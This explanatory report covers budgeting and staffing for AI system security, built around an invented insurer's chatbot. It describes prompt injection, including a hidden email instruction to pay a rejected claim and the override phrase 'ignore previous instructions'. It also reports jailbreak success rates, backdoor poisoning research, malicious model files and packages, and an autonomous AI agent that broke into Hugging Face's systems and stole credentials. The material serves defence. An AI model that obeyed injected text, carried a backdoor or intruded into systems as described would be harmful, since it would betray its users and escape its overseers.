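# A separate budget and discipline for AI system security

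## What is AI system security, and what could be separated from IT security?

AI system security is the work of protecting AI models, their data and the software around them from theft, tampering and misuse by attackers. An organisation that uses AI will normally already have an IT security programme that protects its networks, software, accounts and data, and it has to decide how much of the new work that programme should take on. This decision often comes up when there is a bill to pay. Suppose a home insurer (invented, as are its figures below) pays to use an outside developer's language model and connects it to its policy documents, so that a chatbot can answer customers' questions about claims. Before launch, somebody has to attack the chatbot to see whether one customer could make it reveal another customer's file, and outside testers quote a price for this. The claims department ordered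 the chatbot, the IT department will run it, and the security department already pays for tests of the company's website, so each could reasonably argue that another department should pay.

The insurer can look up who has to test in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies. It separates the developer, who creates or adapts a model, from the "system operator", the business that deploys it. Developers have to test what they release, and the operator has to test again before deployment, with the developer's support. ETSI recommends that both use independent testers whose skills fit the AI system. A firm that adapts a model it bought, for instance by training it further on its own claims files, also becomes a developer and takes on both sets of duties. ETSI also recommends that developers treat a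 major update as a new model and test it again, so the insurer should expect to pay for testing more than once. The standard does not specify which department should pay.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

People also use the phrase "AI security" for other work. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) distinguish three areas, called Secure, Defend and Thwart. Secure means protecting the AI systems that an organisation uses, and it matches AI system security as defined above. Defend means using AI for security work, such as sorting alerts from a company's network. Thwart means preparing for attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing fraudulent emails. Cuthill explained the split by saying that "AI is entering organizations'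 awareness in different ways", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The consultancy BCG makes the same division into "security for AI", "AI for security" and "AI-enabled threats".

The difference matters when someone reads a budget. A line marked "AI security" may cover only a subscription to a tool that sorts alerts, which does not protect the insurer's chatbot. The two jobs can overlap, though. Some security teams are trying out AI agents, which are models connected to tools and accounts so that they can take actions, to detect intruders and shut them out. Because such an agent is itself an AI system that intruders can attack, protecting it is a Secure job, even though the company bought it to Defend.

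American documents now call the same subject "SI" security, for superintelligence, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The draft guide by Megas and colleagues is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, and NIST staff are still reviewing public comments on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), also uses "SI systems" where earlier editions used "AI systems".

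AI system security concerns harm that an attacker sets out to cause. AI safety is a separate subject that concerns unintended harm, such as wrong medical advice from a model with gaps in its training data. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) make this distinction in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* and add that a security failure can turn into a safety failure, as when an attacker takes over a self-driving car and it crashes.

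### The parts that need protection

According to Lin and colleagues, a security problem requires a valuable asset, an adversary who wants it and a weakness that the adversary can use. An AI system has several kinds of assets. *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021) lists five places open to attack: the data, the model, the communication between the parts, the people, and the whole system in its environment. More than four years later, Megas and colleagues also name prompts and agents.

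Training data is the material a model learned from. The developer holds most of it and the insurer will probably never see it, but the insurer is responsible for guarding any claims files it uses to adapt the model. An attacker may want to copy training data or tamper with it so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Specialists call this tampering data poisoning. Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who can reach the file containing them can copy it. The weights stay on the developer's machines if the insurer uses the model over the internet, but are on the insurer's machines if it runs the model itself. A good deal of ordinary software surrounds the model: the web page where a customer types, the interface that carries requests to the model, the databases, and the code libraries.

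A prompt is whatever text the model receives as input. It includes the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the customer never sees and that set the chatbot's tone and limits. ETSI recommends that developers log changes to these instructions, since editing a sentence can alter what the system does much as editing code can. Retrieved text consists of passages that the software fetches from sources such as policy documents or emails and gives to the model along with the customer's question. Anyone who can write in those sources can attempt prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in the text as if they came from its user.

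Agent credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a model act in other systems. If the insurer later allows its chatbot to pay small claims, the chatbot will need an account in the payment system, and an attacker who can steer the model can use that account. ETSI requires developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function.

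These parts rarely have a single owner. At the insurer, the developer holds the weights, the claims department writes the system prompt, the IT department runs the web page and the databases, and the security department issues the credentials. Testing the whole chatbot means testing the work of all four, which partly explains why nobody offers to pay for it.

Security specialists sort possible damage into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. An attacker can breach it without breaking into anything, by sending chosen queries to a model trained on medical records and inferring from the answers whether a particular patient's record was among them. Integrity means that data and systems stay as their owners intended and do what they should. An attacker can violate it by slightly changing an image of a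 stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit. Availability means that a service works when people need it. An attacker can reduce it by sending queries that make a model use as much computing time as possible, which makes other users wait. These examples follow NIST's (2025) classification of attacks on machine learning, which lists confidentiality under "privacy".

NIST also distinguishes attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data from those that resemble any other cyberattack and target the platform on which the model runs. For example, a thief who wants the insurer's customer files might question the chatbot cleverly, or might steal an administrator's password and never touch the model. This distinction directly affects who should do the work, because AI system security has to deal with both kinds of attack, and the existing security staff already deal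 with the second.

ETSI classes AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. This describes the subject matter, but an organisation can still give AI security its own team and budget, as a hospital can with cardiology, which is part of medicine.

### How a security budget works

The chief information security officer (CISO) runs general IT security. The CISO typically requests a budget once a year, and the finance chief and other senior executives approve it, cut it or, less often, raise it. The request usually starts from the previous year's budget. To argue for a change, CISOs compare themselves with their peers. Common measures for money and headcount include security spending as a share of IT spending and as a share of revenue, according to the *Security Budget Benchmark Report* (2025) from IANS, a research firm that serves security executives. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI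 demands within flat budgets* describes spending that changes in small, tightly managed steps.

When a company sets its security budget as a share of IT spending, the money for protecting an AI system can depend on which department buys it, even though the system needs the same protection either way. Suppose the insurer spends 40 million euros a year on IT and sets security at 5 per cent of that, or 2 million. If the IT department buys the chatbot for 1 million, the CISO gets another 50,000. If the claims department buys the same chatbot out of its own funds, IT spending doesn't change and the CISO gets nothing extra.

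A CISO can also argue from risk. Companies keep risk registers, which list what could go wrong and usually estimate how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft revision of NIST guidance, explains how registers from individual systems and departments are combined into a risk profile of the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders can give technology risks suitable oversight and resources. The insurer's CISO would enter "chatbot reveals a customer's file" and compare the expected loss with the testers' price. ETSI allows this kind of comparison, since operators may consider the cost of a control (any measure that lowers a security risk) in line with their tolerance for risk. Ranking the entries is difficult, however. In a collection of essays on cyber budgeting from KPMG (2026), David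 Neuman, formerly CISO of the cloud company Rackspace, writes about "risk compression", the growing difficulty of telling real risks from ones that matter less.

Once the executives have approved the security budget, the CISO generally controls the security staff, their tools and the contracts with outside testers, and writes the security rules for other departments. The CISO can usually also move money within the budget, for example from a delayed firewall purchase to a test of the chatbot. These powers vary by company, but they tend not to cover the AI project itself, because other executives choose the model, own the data and set the launch date. According to TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026), CISOs could take the blame for AI incidents that they cannot prevent, and experts want their authority to match their accountability. IANS's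 *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) reports that the CISO's job at large companies keeps expanding while key resources lag behind.

### Money, people and procedures

An organisation can give AI system security its own budget, staff or procedures, separate from the general security programme, and it can do any one of these without the others.

Separate money means a dedicated budget for AI system security, which nobody can spend on other security work without a decision to move it. The insurer's CISO would then need such a decision to spend the chatbot's test money on an emergency repair elsewhere. Separate people are staff whose main job is AI system security, whoever they report to. Separate procedures are tests, approval steps and emergency plans that apply only to AI systems.

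Security teams often get more money without getting more people. Steve Martano, quoted in IANS's *The Latest Security Budget Trends & Benchmarks*, hears from CISOs who have "budget for tooling but not for staff increases", so their teams cannot make full use of the tools. He is talking about security tools in general, but a company that buys a product for testing chatbots and hires nobody to run it would be in the same position. A company can also hire a specialist without providing a budget, so that the specialist has to ask the CISO to pay for every test. Procedures can be added without new money or new staff. ETSI, for example, requires an incident management plan and a recovery plan for AI systems, and existing staff could write both.

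One way to staff AI security is an absorbed arrangement, in which the existing security staff look after AI systems along with everything else. At the insurer, the manager who books the yearly website test adds the chatbot to the same contract and pays from the general security budget. Alspach (2026), in *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027*, reports signs that companies are asking security leaders to protect AI without added funds. His main source, Gary Brickhouse, is CISO of GuidePoint Security, which sells security services and would gain from larger budgets. An absorbed arrangement can still be funded. The insurer could raise the general budget by the price of the chatbot test without hiring anyone.

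In an embedded arrangement, AI specialists work inside the security team and report to the CISO. The insurer might hire two engineers who have trained models themselves. They would plan the chatbot's test, brief the outside testers and interpret the results, while their colleagues look after the website and the network. Their salaries and tests may come out of the general security budget or a dedicated one, so an outsider cannot infer how a company funds its specialists from the fact that they are embedded.

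A stand-alone arrangement gives AI system security a unit with its own head and its own budget. Job titles don't reliably show whether a company has such a unit. Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, describes the spread of the title "head of AI security" while companies have yet to settle who is accountable for governing AI. Someone with that title may lead a few specialists under the CISO, which is an embedded arrangement, or may run a unit outside the CISO's department. If the insurer chose a stand-alone unit, the unit's director might report to the chief risk officer, commission and pay for the chatbot's test, and decide whether the chatbot had passed. The unit would still depend on the CISO's staff for the network, the login system and the overnight monitoring, so the director and the CISO would have to agree in advance who takes charge when an attacker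 gets in with a stolen password and then misuses the chatbot's account.

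## Which attacks on a running model do ordinary security controls stop?

The insurer's CISO already pays for encryption, access limits and logging. The security team also caps how many requests an account can send in a given time (rate limiting) and gives each account only the permissions its job requires (least privilege). These controls suit attacks on files, servers and passwords. They do much less against an attacker who only sends the chatbot text or pictures, as a customer would. Such attacks are the main argument for treating AI system security as a separate subject.

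### Stolen weights, open servers and leaked keys

A thief can copy a file of model weights in the same ways as a customer database, so the usual protections apply. The owner can limit who reads the file, encrypt it, log every access and raise an alarm when a very large file leaves the network. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls that computer can copy them from its memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk with hardware that isolates a running program even from the machine's administrators. Cloud companies already sell it for other sensitive data.

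*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank areas of work. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. The two priorities chiefly concern leading developers, whose weights foreign governments might try to steal. An insurer, for example, has no weights to lose if it uses a developer's model over the internet. If it runs a model that anyone can download, the only weights worth stealing are those it has trained further on its own claims files.

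An attacker may not need to steal anything if a model server is open to the internet. If an employee installs one for a trial and never sets a password, a stranger who finds it can run jobs on the company's expensive processors, copy or tamper with the models and, with some workflow tools, run any program on the machine. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, calls such risks "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". A password and a firewall would prevent most of them.

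Finding the server is harder, because security scanners identify software by comparing its responses with a catalogue of known products, and the main catalogues largely lack entries for AI software, according to Yang and colleagues. Scanners also check whether a program's version falls within a range known to be faulty. This check fails with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, because it labels its versions with build numbers such as b7824. Tencent's free tool adds more than 1,400 rules covering over 75 AI components, and it uses the same matching method as older scanners. The insurer's existing staff could therefore close this gap by adding entries to a familiar kind of tool.

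Agent credentials also look like a familiar problem at first, since companies have long given passwords and keys to automated programs. If the insurer's chatbot can pay small claims, a thief with its key can log in to the payment system as the chatbot. The security team can make keys expire within minutes, cancel a stolen one and restrict what each key allows. If a key only permits payments of up to 300 euros to bank accounts already on file, a thief can do little with it.

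These methods are harder to apply to large numbers of agents. In *AI Defense Matrix* (2026), a chart of the AI assets that companies need to defend, Zeltser and Yu argue that traditional identity systems cannot handle agents that create many short-lived credentials and pass permissions to one another. FDD, a Washington think tank, adds in a comment to NIST, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), that NIST's catalogue of controls assumes an organisation can trace each action to a particular actor. That becomes difficult when agents start other agents. A company with hundreds of agents would have to solve this problem, which hardly arises with a single chatbot that uses one account.

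### Prompt injection

Least privilege also helps when an attacker, instead of stealing a key, gets the chatbot to misuse its own, which prompt injection can do. For example, a customer's email might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to pay a claim that the insurer has rejected. The usual checks find nothing wrong because the email comes from a real customer and contains no virus, and the chatbot logs in to the payment system with a valid key.

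Many security specialists compare this with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Software uses the language SQL to give commands to many databases. A badly built site pastes whatever a visitor types into a search box straight into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database return all its records. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. They put a placeholder in the command where the visitor's text would go, and send the text separately. The database then treats that text as data, even if it contains SQL.

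David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the Centre published in December 2025. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. It has no equivalent of the gap in an SQL command. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the outside text as data or training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

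In the article, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Because it may never be possible to prevent this completely, David C recommends limiting what a successful attack can achieve, mostly through familiar security measures. Conventional software outside the model should restrict its actions. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's, so a chatbot reading a customer's email could look up only that customer's claims. Staff should log the model's inputs, outputs and actions, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones can give early warning. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

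These measures reduce the damage from an attack more than its chance of succeeding, and the security team needs to know that attacks can still succeed. Attackers can get around a filter that blocks phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" by endlessly rewording them, but a manager who thinks the problem is like SQL injection might buy such a filter and consider the problem solved.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

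Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives unusually detailed attack success rates. The table shows these rates with and without a filter that checks incoming text for injected instructions.

| Test | Attacker's method | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1,804 attacks chosen from public contests | 0.1% with one attempt, 1.0% with 15 | Not tested |
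| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, the same 40 scenarios | Stronger automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
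| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None, with a second safeguard that blocks risky actions |

The same model failed in one in a thousand attempts or in more than half, depending on the test. The security company Gray Swan built the fixed benchmark from attacks that had worked against several models. Attacks succeeded against the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, in 9.2 per cent of cases within 15 attempts, and against most others in 24 to 53 per cent. This comparison between developers is rough because Gray Swan apparently tests the other models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

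A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. In the September figures, the rate for the same model was 4.8 per cent, after Gray Swan had added new attacks and the test conditions had changed. The article's headline was based on a separate browser test, in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. On the later set of 110 scenarios, about 2 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them. The browser results are good evidence that the safeguards work against known attacks, but weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who studies Opus 5 and adapts.

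The coding tests do use an attacker that adapts, and they probably overstate the danger. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios it then used for the test. As Anthropic points out, real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and repeated attempts raise the chance that somebody will notice.

A model's results in one use are a poor guide to its results in another. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer's screen, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Fable 5.1 showed the opposite pattern in September, when its weak point was coding. The insurer should therefore ask for results on reading customers' messages and using a payment system. PromptArmor, which sells checks on AI suppliers,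 has a benchmark that comes closer to such work. *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and PromptArmor says its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider.

Even a success rate of 0.1 per cent can be too high when attempts take little effort. If an attacker sent 1,000 emails and each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Rate limits stop one sender from making 1,000 attempts on the insurer, but not from writing once to each of 1,000 companies.

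### Altered inputs and extraction through queries

An attacker can also make a model give a wrong answer without giving it any instructions. Suppose the insurer uses a model to estimate repair costs from photographs of damage. A customer could change some of the pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model's estimate doubles. Specialists call this evasion, and the altered photograph an adversarial example. Encryption and access limits don't help, because the photograph is a valid file from a customer who is allowed to send it. Rate limits help somewhat, because finding an alteration that works can take many queries, and so does the old insurance practice of having a person check large claims.

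Developers can make the model itself more resistant through adversarial training, which adds altered examples and their correct answers to the training data. This reduces the number of alterations that work, but some may still work. It also requires people who can train models, and few security departments employ any.

Someone can also copy a model by sending it a large number of questions, recording the answers and training another model on them. Developers call this distillation when they do it with their own models, and model extraction when someone does it without permission. Encrypting the weights file doesn't prevent it, because the copier doesn't need the file. Logins, rate limits and logs make copying slower and easier to detect, but someone who spreads the questions over many accounts can look like many ordinary customers.

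Some developers therefore examine what users ask as well as how often. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic has safeguards against distillation attempts on Claude Fable 5, and that users can see when a safeguard has passed their request to an older model. Copying mostly harms the developer, who paid for the training. The insurer would lose something only if it had paid to adapt a model.

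The insurer has more reason to worry about data extraction. A chatbot can reveal a customer's file in two ways, and ordinary controls stop only one of them. In the first, the software fetches the wrong customer's documents and passes them to the model. Access limits prevent this if the software checks the customer's identity before it searches, because the model cannot reveal a document it never received. In the second, the developer or the insurer trained the model on claims files, and the model reproduces parts of them or gives answers that let an attacker work out whose files they were. Access limits cannot separate one customer's data from another's inside the weights, so the insurer would have to keep the files out of training, remove the names first or use a training method that limits how much the model retains about any one person.

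| Attack | How it works | Existing controls that help | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights from storage | An intruder copies the model file | Access limits, encryption, logging of large transfers | Copying from memory while the model runs |
| Abuse of an exposed interface | A stranger uses an unprotected model server | Passwords, firewalls, rate limits, software updates | Servers that scanners fail to recognise |
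| Stolen agent credentials | A thief logs in as the agent | Least privilege, short-lived keys, logging | Tracing actions when agents start other agents |
| Prompt injection | The model follows instructions hidden in text | Least privilege limits the damage; logging reveals repeated attempts | Some attacks still succeed, within the agent's permissions |
| Altered inputs | Small changes to an input cause a wrong answer | Rate limits, human checks of important decisions | Valid files from genuine users can still mislead the model |
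| Copying a model through queries | A copier trains a new model on the answers | Logins, rate limits, logging | Slow copying through many accounts |
| Extracting data through queries | Answers reveal private records | Access limits on the documents that the software fetches | Data that the model retained from training |

### Why models are hard to patch

Security teams usually find weaknesses and patch them. A tester reports a flaw, a programmer corrects the code, customers install the new version, and the tester repeats the attack to confirm that it fails. The insurer can follow this routine for an open server or a badly protected key, but several of its steps fail when the weakness is in the model.

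An attack on a running model may not depend on any faulty code that developers could fix. In prompt injection, the attacker writes part of the text the model is given, and the model continues that text, as its developers built it to do.

The repeat test does not give a clear answer either. A parameterised query blocks the same SQL injection every time, whereas a model may resist an attack 199 times and fail on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues write that testers have to ask how often a model misbehaves and under which variations of an attack. Somebody at the insurer would have to decide how many successful attacks in 200 attempts are acceptable, which ordinary test reports don't allow for because they list flaws as open or closed. The success rate can also depend on a model's settings. The stronger coding attacker had a success rate of 19 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 when the model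 reasoned at length before answering and 40 per cent when it did not.

Finally, a lasting repair can require the developer to retrain the model. Retraining can change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, and the insurer then has to test the new version. A customer that reaches the model over the internet cannot retrain it, but can add filters, cut its permissions or return to an earlier version about as quickly as it installs a patch. The filter in Anthropic's harder coding test cut the attack success rate from 57 to 13 per cent.

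However, these additions can interfere with one another. Anthropic's products have safeguards that detect requests related to hacking and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, the safeguards passed on about 64 per cent of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had apparently made another kind easier. But the older model may have received the more aggressive attacks, and the two models did equally well on the fixed benchmark. Anthropic says it is working on how its safeguards interact. The insurer would find such a problem only by testing the whole product with all its safeguards switched on.

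### Using the AI Defense Matrix to decide what is new

The chart by Zeltser and Yu helps sort old security problems from new ones. Its eight rows are types of assets, such as training data or AI models. Its six columns are the functions into which NIST divides security work: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An asset gets its own row only if defending it requires AI-specific considerations, processes or tools. Everything else belongs in the older Cyber Defense Matrix, which covers general IT security.

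The insurer doesn't need an AI specialist to apply the row for AI agent identities to its claims-paying chatbot. Under "govern", it amends its existing rule for automated programs to set who may approve an agent's account. Under "identify", it adds the chatbot to its list of such accounts. Under "protect", Zeltser and Yu list narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and OAuth, a standard that websites have used for years to give one program limited access to another.

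"Detect" is different because, after a prompt injection, a valid account makes a permitted payment at a normal time of day, which conventional monitoring would not flag. To catch it, staff would have to compare the payment with what the customer asked for and with the text the chatbot read. Under "respond", they cancel the credentials and end the session, as they would for any account. They also need to find and remove the text that misled the chatbot, or the chatbot may read it again. "Recover" means setting up the account again, which is routine.

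One of the six boxes clearly needs new skills and another partly does, yet the whole row counts as AI-specific. The criterion is too easy to meet, because almost any new kind of software needs some special "considerations", as databases and mobile phones did when companies first adopted them. It also applies to assets, while a CISO buys tools and hires people for particular tasks. Zeltser and Yu label only three of the chart's 48 boxes "generic", but others also describe ordinary work, such as "data access control" for training data, or restoring a dataset from a clean copy.

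For the AI models row, Zeltser and Yu write that no traditional security tool protects the weights of models that a company runs itself. But when they match their rows to guidelines from SANS, a security training organisation, protecting weights through least privilege and encryption appears under "Conventional Security Controls". The row also includes models that a company uses over the internet, because, they say, the teams and tools overlap. But by their own account, models the company runs need weight protection, models it uses over the internet need checks on the supplier, and different departments often do those jobs.

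Zeltser and Yu used the criterion to remove ordinary graphics processors and software containers from an earlier version, and to leave out employees' everyday use of AI, because general security methods cover them. The criterion also correctly includes the row that covers prompts and retrieved text, since prompt injection has no conventional fix. The insurer could keep the criterion and apply it to each box by asking whether its current staff could do the task with their current tools and some new instructions. For the claims-paying chatbot, the work that may need new money or new people would then be monitoring what the agent does, tracing the text that misled it and testing for prompt injection.

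## What risks come with models and data from outside?

An attacker can compromise the insurer's chatbot before the insurer has installed anything, by tampering with the model, its training data or the software around it.

Suppose the insurer's second project is a model that sorts incoming claims letters. The letters contain medical details, so the insurer wants to run the model on its own machines. A developer has trained a suitable model, mostly on text from public websites, and posted the weights on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. Another user has posted a compressed copy that runs on cheaper computers. The insurer's engineer downloads this copy, installs a software package to connect it to the claims system, and trains it further on 20,000 old letters and a set of sample letters from a data supplier. Each of these steps gives an attacker a chance to tamper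 with the model, its training data or the connecting software.

| Step | What an attacker could tamper with | Who could catch it there |
|---|---|---|
| Public websites and datasets | Text that the developer will later collect | The developer, by filtering |
| The developer's training | Training examples or the weights | The developer |
| Model-sharing site | The model file, the scripts and settings beside it, or the publisher's name | The site's scanners, or the engineer who downloads it |
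| Software package | Code that runs on installation | The package index, outside researchers, or the insurer's scanners |
| The insurer's own training | The supplier's sample letters | The insurer |

The insurer can inspect what it downloads and buys, but it has to rely on the developer for the first two steps.

Attackers can exploit this chain in three ways. They can attach malicious code to a model or package, and the code then runs on the engineer's computer like any other malware. They can poison data that the developer or the insurer then uses to train a model. Or they can pass on a finished model with a backdoor in its weights. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Poisoned data can create one, but anyone who can train an open model can also put one in directly.

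Ordinary scanners look for known malware, suspicious code and faulty software versions, so they catch much of the malicious code. They miss poisoned data and backdoors, because a poisoned document is just text and a backdoor is spread through billions of numbers in a model.

### Malicious code in model files and packages

Some file formats store a model as instructions for rebuilding it, which the loading program carries out. An attacker can add code to these instructions, and it runs when someone opens the file. Such files still reach popular sharing sites without setting off security checks, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries published in March 2026. Newer formats such as safetensors store the weights as plain numbers, so the loading program has nothing to execute.

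A safe format would not have protected the victims of a fake model that appeared in May 2026. OpenAI had just released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text, which an insurer might well want. The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers copied its description word for word and posted their own version under the name Open-OSS. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, explains that the malware was in a script beside the model. The attackers instructed users to run the script, which printed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole passwords and login sessions from Windows computers.

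The fake model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names matching one of two auto-generated patterns. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. Ordinary controls could have stopped the attack. An engineer could have checked the publisher's name, and many companies already block unapproved scripts on office computers. Antivirus software was a weaker defence because the malware tried to disable Windows' own protections.

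Checking the publisher's name would not have helped in the LiteLLM attack of 24 March 2026. LiteLLM is a widely used package that lets a program call many developers' models in the same way. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that the LiteLLM project ran whenever it prepared a release. This gave them the project's credentials for PyPI, the main index of Python packages. They used the credentials to publish two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them.

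Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual rate of roughly 1,700. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of installations automatically took the newest version.

The attack did not depend on how models work, and the same code could have been hidden in a package for drawing charts. PyPI recommends two ordinary defenses. A lock file lists the exact version of every package with a fingerprint of its contents, so an installation never picks up a new version unexpectedly. A cooldown makes the installer ignore anything published in, for example, the last three days, which is far longer than this attack lasted. Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to scan for known weaknesses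 and let urgent fixes through. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says the company's automated scanning blocked both versions within seconds. If so, its customers were protected without any AI-specific product.

Malware inside a model file is harder for ordinary tools to detect. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were in GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text that the model reads.

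An account called Mir2k had posted two of these models with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that loading software never reads. In one of them the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. On the day of the scan, Mir2k changed both templates so that each model would begin every reply with a command that unpacked and started the hidden program if the user ran it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that copies from before that day contain the program but lack the trigger. An engineer who had tested the model a week earlier would have seen it behave normally, and a routine update would then have added the trigger.

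The other three models targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a user typed "What is", the template added a hidden instruction to download and run a script. Denying such an agent permission to run commands would have stopped this. Düzgün also offers a free tool that inspects templates and looks for stray data after the weights. Security staff would need to know that they should run such a check, but they could do so without knowing how to train a model.

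Five models out of 3.27 million is a very low rate, but the figure covers only malware of this kind. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a separate campaign that JFrog found in the same week. One of the campaign's fake models contained no weights at all, yet Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

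An attack on a sharing site would put all its users at risk. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in Hugging Face's data processing and run code on one of its machines. It then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Elastic, which sells security software, says the intruder moved between machines in a familiar way that existing detection rules watch for.

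### How few poisoned documents are enough

Poisoning looks hard if an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data. Earlier experiments assumed shares such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million tokens of poisoned text, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then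 several hundred random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

The researchers measured the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and a rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents, which one person could write as web pages, made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

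The same held when Souly and colleagues trained finished models further, as the insurer plans to do. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed the request. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

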